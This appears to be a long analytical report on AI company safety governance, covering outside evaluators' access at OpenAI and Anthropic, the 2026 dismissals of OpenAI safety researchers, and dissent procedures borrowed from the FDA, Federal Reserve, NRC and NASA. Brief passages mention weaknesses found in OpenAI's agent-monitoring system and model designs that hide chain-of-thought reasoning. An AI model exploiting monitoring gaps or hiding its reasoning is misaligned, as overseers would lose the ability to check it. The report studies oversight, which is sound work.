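How much evaluators can reveal depends on the terms they accept. The non-profit METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June 2026, and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results (METR, 2026).

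In a closer arrangement, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used company devices that never left the premises.

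The two researchers found several weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose the redactions on their own. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

Staff at OpenAI also disagreed about how much METR should see when it investigated the Hugging Face breach that summer. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, another syndicated Journal report, says that Mia Glaese, the executive in charge of safety research, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR would get too little access. The investigators eventually spent six days on site, according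 to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

Anthropic went further in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have desks at the company and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues.

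| Term | OpenAI's pilot, July and August 2026 | Anthropic and METR, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One from METR and one from Redwood | Six from METR |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors |
| Limits on access | Company devices stayed on the premises | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
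| Publication | A broad summary | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with no company veto |
| Redactions | Evaluators could not disclose them independently | Narrow categories, which METR can publicly dispute |

The right to dispute a redaction matters because readers at least learn that something is missing. Withholding the model's architecture is a more serious problem, since some designs could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

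*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report published by The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with Anthropic's and OpenAI's negotiations, who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

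In November, OpenAI brought in its four embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that they receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI concedes is a narrower task than METR had proposed. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

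### Seeing, speaking and being heard

Evaluators risk less than employees, but they still have something to lose. Developers choose their evaluators and decide whom to invite back, so an evaluator who wants more access is in a similar position to a committee member hoping for another term. Under its current arrangement with Anthropic, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the non-profit finishes reviewing a chapter of the company's risk report, and SecureBio probably has this in mind while writing the review.

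METR limits its dependence on developers by refusing payment. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for this work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (free use of their models). In August 2026, METR announced that other funders had committed around $71 million in six months. Developers therefore have less influence over METR through money than through access, which only they can supply.

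Outsiders can also be close to one another. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. This history may help METR's findings be taken seriously on the SSC. It may also mean that a director and an evaluator learned to think about the problem in the same place, so their agreement is less independent than it seems.

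A reviewer prevents harm only if she notices a problem, says so, and persuades the company to act. Multiplying invented chances for each step shows where different reviewers tend to fail:

| Reviewer | Notices the problem | Speaks, having noticed | Company acts, having heard | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee on the committee | 60% | 30% | 50% | 9% |
| Embedded evaluator | 40% | 90% | 30% | 11% |
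| Occasional outside adviser | 15% | 95% | 20% | 3% |

The employee and the evaluator do about equally well here, for opposite reasons. Making the adviser braver would barely help, because she already speaks up nearly every time. She would need more information or more power to do better.

The employee and the evaluator could also help each other. If candid conversations with staff raised the evaluator's chance of noticing a problem from 40% to 55%, her overall chance would rise from 11% to 15%, without employees having to confront anyone in a meeting. In October, METR asked for developers to allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI's November terms limit contact with staff, which makes such conversations difficult. Korbak, one of three researchers OpenAI dismissed after an inquiry into their outside contacts, says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties at all.

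Transluce may eventually come closest to observing how a release decision is made. It and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. Even if that goes ahead, Transluce might learn which test results reached the decision-makers but not who doubted those results.

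## What happens to people who object, and what their colleagues conclude

Farah, the virologist in the imagined release review, has never seen her committee punish anyone. But if a colleague on another team criticises a model and loses her job a month later, Farah will hear about it. She will probably draw a conclusion even if nobody tells her why it happened.

A chilling effect is a fall in people's willingness to speak after they see someone apparently suffer for speaking. The claim that a company has chilled its staff has four premises, and each needs its own evidence:

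| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Someone objects | What she said, and to whom |
| Something bad happens to her | A dismissal, a lost seat or a colder reception from colleagues |
| Colleagues connect the two | What the colleagues believe about the cause |
| They speak less as a result | The share of their doubts they voiced before and afterwards |

The list leaves out the employer's real motive. That motive largely determines whether the company behaved badly, but colleagues can't observe it, so they act on a guess.

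The guess can be reasonable and still be wrong. Imagine a reviewer who thinks there is a 20% chance that her company punishes objectors. She then learns that it has dismissed three outspoken researchers. She reckons that a company that punishes objectors would have a 30% chance of doing this in any given year, and that any other company would have a 5% chance, for unrelated reasons. Her estimate should rise to 60%:

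**(0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 60%**

She also thinks she would have a 40% chance of being penalized for objecting at a company that punishes objectors, and a 10% chance elsewhere. As in the earlier rule for when a member speaks, she sees a 5% chance of achieving something worth 100, and a penalty would be a loss of 20. The last row of the table assumes that the company explains the dismissals in detail, which it would be four times as likely to do if they had nothing to do with objecting.

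| What she knows | Chance that the company punishes objectors | Her own chance of a penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 20% | 16% | 5 > 3.2: speaks |
| Three outspoken researchers have lost their jobs | 60% | 28% | 5 < 5.6: silent |
| The company has also explained why in detail | 27% | 18% | 5 > 3.6: speaks |

The company in this example may have had excellent reasons for the dismissals, but the reviewer would still stop raising objections until she heard them. Conversely, a company that dismissed someone for objecting and invented a believable excuse might not discourage anyone else from objecting.

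### The dismissals of October 2026

The best-documented recent case comes from OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026 (*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, The Free Press Journal). Wang co-led the programme for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. Balesni studied misalignment and whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

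They had warned colleagues about new model designs that might be more capable but harder to understand or control, according to the Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, proposed that companies avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to Greenblatt's draft in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt.

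The dismissals followed a leak inquiry:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | The Information reports that a new technique makes OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but reveals less of its thinking |
| September | OpenAI investigates the leak; its security team questions several employees and asks the three to unlock their personal phones |
| 1 October | OpenAI dismisses the three, a week after the phone checks, in separate meetings that all start at 2 p.m. |
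| 7 October | A research leader tells staff in a memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns |
| 8 October | The three publish their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies |
| 9 October | OpenAI publishes a longer defence |
| 29 October | Twenty House Democrats ask OpenAI to explain |

Investigators found on the phones that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Korbak calls this basic security practice in Silicon Valley. All three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

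In their letter, Korbak and colleagues deny that they were the source of the story and say it damaged their work on cross-company limits. They argue that OpenAI was still writing its rules on outside contacts during the Hugging Face investigation, and that they followed the working norms of the time. They write that if conduct that was normal in September could end a career in October, everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is".

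Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she says the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. By her account, her phone combined the executive's inbox with her own, she opened a sensitive message by mistake, and she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI denies that it punished dissent. In its first statement, which appears in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, it said the three researchers had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Its longer statement of 9 October, which Financial Express prints in full, refers to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' open letter describes. OpenAI also said that it forgives good-faith mistakes, had championed the researchers'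 voices, and has critical debates about safety every day.

### What neither side has shown

OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled or who received it. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). A spokeswoman told the Journal that using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself.

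OpenAI has respectable reasons for saying so little, since it generally keeps employment matters private and describing a leaked secret in detail could leak it again. But according to Korbak's post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company gave him nothing in writing. He says it also gave him no details of what he was supposed to have said to METR, or when, and privacy can't explain withholding those from him.

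The researchers have not shown that their safety concerns led to the dismissals. Korbak believes they did. Balesni publicly called the dismissals pretextual, but The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* also quotes him as partly wishing that it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". The researchers' letter says that senior people at OpenAI supported Balesni's work on monitoring. This makes it less likely that the company dismissed him simply for his views, but is less useful for judging whether his contacts with outsiders were the problem. The deleted messages might have settled part of the dispute in either side's favour.

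The most informative comparison would be between the three and employees who handled information in the same way but hadn't criticised the company. If those employees kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would look weak. Security staff questioned other people in the same inquiry, but OpenAI has not published the findings or said what happened to those people.

The House Democrats asked for some of this evidence. In a letter led by Greg Casar of Texas, they asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Democrats take control of both chambers and gain the power to subpoena on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating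 the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), so OpenAI may find it harder to ignore later questions.

### What their colleagues might conclude

OpenAI staff could easily have connected the dismissals with dissent before they heard the company's full reply. Common Dreams published *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) on the day of the dismissals, eight days before OpenAI's longer statement.

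A colleague who does connect them still has to decide what the offence was, and her answer affects what she stops doing:

| What she thinks the reason was | What she would avoid | Likely effect on a safety review |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearing messages | Unapproved apps | Very little |
| Too much contact with METR or other outsiders | Auditors and outside specialists | Reviewers learn less from outside |
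| Criticism of how OpenAI builds its models | Raising such concerns | Doubts go unspoken |
| She has no idea | Possibly all of these | Potentially the most harmful |

A vague explanation for a dismissal could therefore discourage more speech than a harsh but precise one. If OpenAI had announced that it would dismiss anyone who discussed model designs on Signal, a reviewer who wanted to question a biology test would have had no reason to fear that rule.

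OpenAI has since agreed to let outside assessors talk to its researchers and engineers, though Apollo's terms limit what it can publish from those conversations. thezvi reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. Employees can now see that the company permits some contact with assessors, but they may still be reluctant to share awkward information. Wang has said she worries that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is really going on.

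The evidence that staff have become quieter is weak. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid of raising safety concerns and of talking to third parties. He is well placed to hear this, but he has a dispute with the company and gave no names or numbers. The researchers' own warnings may have added to the fear. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns "could be next, without being told why", which is alarming to read from a former colleague, whether or not it is true.

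Comparing the number of objections before and after 1 October would not show whether staff had become less willing to speak up, because they had more to object to by the autumn. If reviewers had 100 doubts in the spring and voiced 60, then had 150 in the autumn and again voiced 60, the count would be the same even though the share they voiced had fallen from 60% to 40%. An investigator would have to ask people privately about the doubts they did not voice.

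Colleagues can also learn from objectors who keep their jobs. Casar's letter, citing The New York Times, says that months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Constantin's article mentions no punishment of the two employees. Any colleagues who heard about the exchange would have had little reason to become more afraid, but some reason to think that warnings don't work. The breach may have taught them that such warnings can be right, but that doesn't make executives listen.

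### Earlier objectors who lost their posts

The dismissals of October 2026 had precedents, and the employer offered another explanation each time.

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. Managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for complying and said that if Google did not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. Google said it was accepting her resignation, while she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said the paper had ignored too much relevant work. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest, and chief executive Sundar Pichai apologised that the episode had led some people to question their place at the company. Two months later, Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files out of the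 company.

Pichai's apology is unusual evidence because the employer accepted that colleagues had drawn a lesson from someone's departure, while still disputing what had happened. The protest also shows that such a lesson can make people angry enough to speak out, at least for a while and in large numbers.

Gebru objected to a review of her own paper, not as a member of a committee reviewing a model. OpenAI's directors are a closer example of committee dissent because they acted as a board when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but they were objecting to the chief executive's lack of candour, not voting on a release. Altman soon returned, and three of the directors lost their seats. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune (2024) that all three had focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence. According to OpenAI, a law firm's review commissioned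 by the new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety.

Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was one of the three directors. Within days he had signed the staff letter against his own board and said he deeply regretted his part in its actions, ThePrint reported. In Asch's experiments, the majority regained its influence over a subject when the subject's ally joined it. OpenAI employees who sympathised with the directors had now seen one of them change sides and all three leave the board, although on paper they had more power than any member of the Safety Advisory Group.

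OpenAI fired researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI #8*, thezvi's summary of Aschenbrenner's account, also highlights that he had refused to sign the 2023 staff letter and had written a critical memo. OpenAI said nothing for more than a week after he told his story. A spokeswoman later told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal.

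In another disputed dismissal, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, which became public the following month. She had opposed the planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, which the company's well-being advisers also criticised. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company accused her of sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

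| Person or group | What they had opposed | The employer's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, 2020 | Google's handling of her paper | She resigned |
| Three OpenAI directors, 2023 | Altman's conduct as chief executive | A breakdown of trust |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | OpenAI's practices, in a memo | A leak |
| OpenAI safety executive, January 2026 | Erotica in ChatGPT | Discrimination |
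| Wang, Korbak and Balesni, October 2026 | Models that are hard to monitor | Mishandled information |

None of these people is known to have lost a position for objecting during a review as a member of a safety committee. That is weak reassurance, because the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are anonymous and the public might never hear of such a case.

The many alternative explanations in this table could all be true. These cases drew attention because an objector lost a post, and journalists rarely write about objectors who keep theirs. Employees at OpenAI see a similarly skewed sample, because colleagues talk more about dismissals than about uneventful objections. They may therefore overestimate the danger of objecting, and that belief would keep them quiet even if it were wrong.

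Speaking up can also become harder without anyone losing a job. In 2024, Kokotajlo spoke of a "chilling effect" on colleagues trying to publish research on the risks of general AI. He blamed the growing influence of OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff over what researchers could publish. People whose managers edit or delay every critical paper may stop writing such papers.

### Retaliation and later reporting

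Surveys of American workplaces suggest that retaliation and reporting can rise together. Among employees who had reported misconduct, the share who said they had suffered retaliation rose from 44% in 2017 to 79% in 2020, according to surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a non-profit that studies conduct at work. Over the same period, the share of witnesses who reported misconduct rose from 69% to 86%.

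Reporting did not fall, which suggests that seeing retaliation does not always silence people. But the survey did not follow the colleagues of people who suffered retaliation, so reporting could have dropped among those colleagues while it rose elsewhere. More reporting also creates more opportunities for retaliation. Misconduct such as theft or harassment usually breaks a clear rule, whereas Farah's 10% doubt about a virology test involves no accusation and is easier to drop.

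There is better evidence that people respond to seeing someone else penalised. The study of Chinese directors described earlier found that directors were more likely to vote against management after someone in their network was penalised for negligence. Because that penalty was for neglecting a duty, it pushed observers towards objecting. Seeing a director penalised for objecting seems likely to have the opposite effect, but the study did not test this.

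### Staff who speak loudly

AI workers did speak up in 2026, however. In July, after the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. Korbak and colleagues call it the "Pacing the Frontier" petition and say 394 OpenAI employees signed it. Wang, who had coined the term "pacing", was one of them.

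In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", whose text VentureBeat printed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

If OpenAI dismissed a hypothetical 2% of its employees each year for misconduct or poor work, about eight of the 394 signatories would lose their jobs within a year without any retaliation. Any company with hundreds of outspoken employees will sometimes dismiss one for an ordinary reason, so Wang's colleagues would have trouble telling whether her dismissal was retaliation.

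The petition was a fairly comfortable objection, though. It called for an international effort, so no signatory had to oppose a colleague's launch or tell her own employer to fall behind its competitors. It also turned out to be close to what the bosses were prepared to say. In September, Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both endorsed the idea of pacing.

On 24 November, less than eight weeks after the dismissals, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

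OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company had already delayed one stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

Mills's reporting is only limited evidence that the October dismissals didn't frighten everyone at OpenAI into silence. She found people willing to talk, and speaking to a reporter seems riskier than speaking to METR. But her sources included people outside the companies, and she doesn't say how many worked at OpenAI. They also spoke anonymously, as one would expect if they were afraid of being identified.

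Some people do speak under their own names. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". But he was quoting an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, and a senior researcher whom competitors would gladly hire has less to fear than most.

Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that loud objections from staff have achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort involved. He thinks this is partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because companies fear that employees will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep talent. Wiblin is urging people to object, so he has reason to dwell on the successes. If he is right, though, much of the employees' power comes from their numbers, and a reviewer who objects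 alone to one biology test can't threaten the company's ability to hire and keep staff.

### Speaking in a crowd and speaking alone

Signatories share the risk of punishment with everyone else who signs. If OpenAI had punished ten of the 394 at random as a warning to the rest, each would have had about a 2.5% chance of being picked. Someone who objects on a committee of five has less protection, because everyone on it knows who objected.

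Objections in a review are also more specific than those in a petition. People can sign a petition saying that development is moving too fast without mentioning a single test. In a review, Farah has to say that a particular test gave the model only one attempt at each question, while the colleague who designed it sits there ready to defend it. Someone could prove her wrong by the following afternoon, which is much harder to do with a petition's general claim.

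Large numbers of signatures can reflect deference. More than 700 OpenAI employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return in 2023, and when almost everyone signs, the few who don't are easy to identify. Some employees probably signed because they agreed and others because they didn't want to stand out, but it's impossible to tell from the letter who signed for which reason.

Anonymous sources avoid facing either the public or their colleagues, but they usually speak to people who don't make the decisions. A reviewer who tells a journalist that a model is too dangerous may have told the decision-makers first and been ignored, or she may have gone to the journalist because she was afraid to tell them. Mills describes real debate inside the companies, so at least some employees must be arguing with each other, though perhaps informally rather than in review meetings.

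A company could measure the gap by asking the members of its safety committee, in confidence, whether they had signed the July petition and whether they had objected to anything in their last three reviews. If most had signed and few had objected, the company would then have to ask whether there had been so little to object to in the models they reviewed.

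## Ballots, written dissents and protected channels

If a company runs that survey and finds that most of its reviewers signed the July petition but hardly any objected in a review, telling them to be braver would probably achieve little. The company could instead change how the committee votes, give objectors a way to demand a written answer, or open a channel that bypasses the committee.

Other institutions have used procedures like these for years, and each deals with a different obstacle:

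| Procedure | Obstacle it reduces | Obstacle that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous vote | Following earlier voters | Fear, if everyone later learns who voted which way |
| Published transcript | Poor preparation | Fear of looking foolish, which it may increase |
| Written dissent that someone must answer | Futility | Fear, if the objector has to sign it |
| Anonymous channel | Fear | Futility, if nobody has to act on the report |

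### Voting at the same time

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts for advice on its hardest decisions about new drugs and medical devices. Until the summer of 2007, panel members usually voted aloud in turn, explaining their votes as they went. In 1999, a panel voted on the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew five years later because of heart risks. When the chair called on a Dr Katona to start, Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

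Since August 2007, members have voted at the same time, nearly always by pressing a button. They say how they voted, and why, only after the votes are locked in.

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change from voting in turn to voting simultaneously to estimate how often panellists had followed one another. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions about new drugs. Panels were unanimous on 48% of questions when they voted in turn and on 29% when they voted simultaneously.

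That drop could have other causes, such as harder applications after 2007, so Newham and Midjord built a statistical model of how panellists vote. In the model, some members rely only on their own reading of the evidence, while others also take account of the votes they have just heard. The simultaneous votes show how members behave when they have nobody to follow, and the sequence of the earlier votes shows how much hearing other votes swayed them.

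About half of the panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only about 9% of sequential votes were "herd votes" of this kind, because the earlier votes often agreed with a member's own view or were too evenly split to sway her. But panels cast about 13 votes per question, so there was roughly one herd vote per question, which is enough to turn a 12–1 result into a unanimous one.

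The FDA's temporary panel members were more easily swayed (55%) than regular ones (38%). Newcomers to a safety committee might be too, although the FDA's temporary members may also have known less about the panel's usual subjects. In the model, voting in turn did the most damage when each member's information was imprecise. This is a concern for AI developers, whose tests are much cruder than clinical trials.

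In the model, panellists learn from each other only through votes, but an FDA panel usually talks for most of a day before voting. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou argue that the new rule mainly improved those conversations. When everyone votes at once, a member can no longer sit quietly through the discussion and learn what her colleagues think from the votes cast before hers, so she has to ask them beforehand.

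Chan and Markou analysed transcripts of 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. To measure how widely a discussion ranged, they placed its words on a kind of map, where words with similar meanings sit close together, and calculated how far the words spread. Discussions ranged more widely after the change, and members' speaking time became more equal.

| Measure | Before August 2007 | After |
|---|---|---|
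| Questions in the meeting addressed to a named panel member | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| Unanimous votes | 45% | 26% |
| Approved drugs later withdrawn over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 | 5 of 145 |
| Drugs that later needed a first boxed warning (the FDA's most serious) | 14 of 43 | 6 of 68 |

Chan and Markou estimate that broader discussion explains about 52% of the fall in unanimity, and that the remainder is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that herding is at best an incomplete explanation. But the margin of error around the remainder is wide enough to include the whole original effect, so their data can't rule out a large role for herding.

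The drug safety results are promising but less certain. Drugs approved later have had less time for their dangers to emerge. When Chan and Markou allowed for this, they still found a fall in new boxed warnings but no significant change in withdrawals. Every panel switched at once, leaving no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its rules on conflicts of interest in the same period. But the panels did not simply become more cautious, since they recommended about the same share of drugs as before.

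A company can use simultaneous votes without settling the dispute about herding, because both studies favour them. It would also have to consider the speaking order in the discussion. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of the FDA's panel on heart and circulation devices, found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. The study covered only meetings with a minority, so it doesn't show how often a panel became unanimous.

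The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could collect all the members' verdicts at the same moment before making her own decision, without any change to OpenAI's rules. This would take a few minutes and show her what the members thought, though she could still ignore their verdicts.

FDA panellists vote simultaneously but not secretly. They have to defend their votes publicly a few minutes later, so the method would do little to protect a member who fears for her job. The panellists are outside experts, and Chan and Markou acknowledge that employees who meet repeatedly might vote more strategically. They also suggest that the method could be more valuable in such committees, because their members have more to lose by disagreeing.

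Voting also matters only if someone asks the committee to vote. In July 2025 the FDA convened a new kind of expert panel to reconsider warnings on hormone therapy. Two critics quoted by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, said that the panelists presented their opinions one after another and that the agency didn't ask them to deliberate or make a recommendation.

### When outsiders will read the transcript

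The US Federal Reserve accidentally ran a rough test of whether publishing what members say stops them from hiding their doubts. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff prepare the minutes. Members thought the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and all future ones after a five-year delay.

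Greenspan had warned Congress that members who expected publication would stop testing half-formed ideas, leaving "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found evidence that he was at least partly right. Members became less inclined to voice disagreement with the chair once they knew outsiders would read their remarks. In a VoxEU article about the study, Meade and Stasavage add that frequent off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions gave way to more prepared statements.

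Comparing meetings before and after 1993 can mislead because the economy also changed, and members may have had less to disagree about. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, therefore compared members who had little experience of setting monetary policy with those who had more. Both groups faced the same economy at the same meetings, but the less experienced members still had to establish their reputations, which gave them more reason to worry about what outsiders would think.

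In the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for, the newer members began to use more numbers and cover more topics relative to their experienced colleagues. In the more spontaneous discussion of interest rate policy, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and voiced less disagreement. Publicity seems to have made them prepare more but also conform more.

Hansen and colleagues then examined whose topics other members took up later. Newer members gained influence after 1993, particularly over Greenspan, which suggests that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. But influence is an imperfect measure of decision quality, because a newcomer could shape the whole discussion with excellent figures and still keep quiet when the chair proposed the wrong rate.

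For a safety committee, the second half of the meeting is probably the greater concern. A reviewer can spend days preparing her summary of the biology tests, but she may have only a moment to decide whether to challenge the chair's conclusion. A verbatim transcript might improve her summary but discourage her from challenging the chair.

If members expect outsiders to read the transcript, they could also settle their differences privately beforehand and then hold a polite meeting. The transcript would be a complete record of the meeting but would omit the disagreement.

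A short record would avoid some of this. It could give each member's position, her main reason and what evidence would change her mind, without reproducing every clumsy question she asked. OpenAI's leadership appoints SAG members each year, so if the record went only to leadership, leadership could use it to decide whom to replace. If the record also went to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the committee could notice if members who disagreed kept being replaced.

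### Putting a disagreement in writing

A member who loses a vote may have no recourse except to complain or resign. Some technical agencies have formal procedures for dissent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) divides these into reporting channels, which make sure leaders hear a dissenting view, and resolution channels, which are also meant to settle the question. Agencies tend to use resolution channels when the disagreement is technical.

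The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two procedures for staff dissent. Under one, the non-concurrence process, an employee asked to sign off on a document can decline and explain why in writing. Managers must respond in writing before the document becomes final. The employee doesn't need to start a dispute, because the request for her signature gives her an occasion to object.

The NRC's Differing Professional Opinions process handles disagreements with an established position. An employee submits her objection, and a three-person panel reviews it. Ideally, the panel members know the subject and work outside her chain of command. A surrogate can represent her if she wants to stay anonymous, and she can appeal if she thinks the decision hasn't dealt with her concern.

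In an AI company, this would help a reviewer who expects to lose every argument in the meeting, because she would not need to persuade the chair, only three people who had not already committed to the launch.

A dissent channel like the NRC's would do less for a reviewer who fears retaliation. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that this fear has often deterred government employees from using dissent channels, and that retaliation has occasionally happened even though most agencies forbid it. She doesn't say how often it has happened, or how many technical decisions the NRC has changed because of its process, so the case for that process rests more on its design than on its results.

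A surrogate also offers less anonymity on a small committee. If Farah, the imaginary virologist, is the only member who understands viruses, Ana will know who wrote a four-page objection to the virology test, even if someone else presents it. An objection about security or launch dates would be harder to trace.

NASA developed its formal dissent process after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven. Under its rules, someone who takes part in a decision can agree with it, disagree but support it, or disagree strongly enough to require a higher-level review. In the last case, the two sides jointly write a document that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position and recommendation, and they take it to the next level of management. A dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency.

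Writing the document jointly should expose some disagreements that rest on a misunderstanding. It also makes it harder for a manager to pass on a weak version of an engineer's argument. The option to disagree but support the decision lets people express a doubt without claiming that it should stop the launch, a distinction missing from Farah's briefing.

A 2006 shuttle launch shows how recorded dissent can work when the objectors lose. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank and damage the shuttle. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle were damaged. Scolese and O'Connor kept their objections on the record but did not appeal, because they accepted that the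 danger was mainly to the vehicle. Discovery launched that July and returned safely.

The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since even risky launches usually succeed. But everybody knew who had objected, what they feared and why Griffin had accepted the risk. Scolese later became acting head of NASA, so his colleagues could see that opposing a launch hadn't ended his career. Both objectors were already very senior, though, so a junior engineer might have found their example less reassuring.

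### What AI developers offer

No leading AI developer appears to have published a procedure like NASA's or the NRC's for its safety committee. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions neither votes nor recorded dissent. It lists "employee escalation", automated monitoring and user complaints among the ways the company may discover a safety incident. Escalation could help an employee who has seen a model do something dangerous, but a reviewer who thinks an upcoming launch is a mistake has no incident to report yet.

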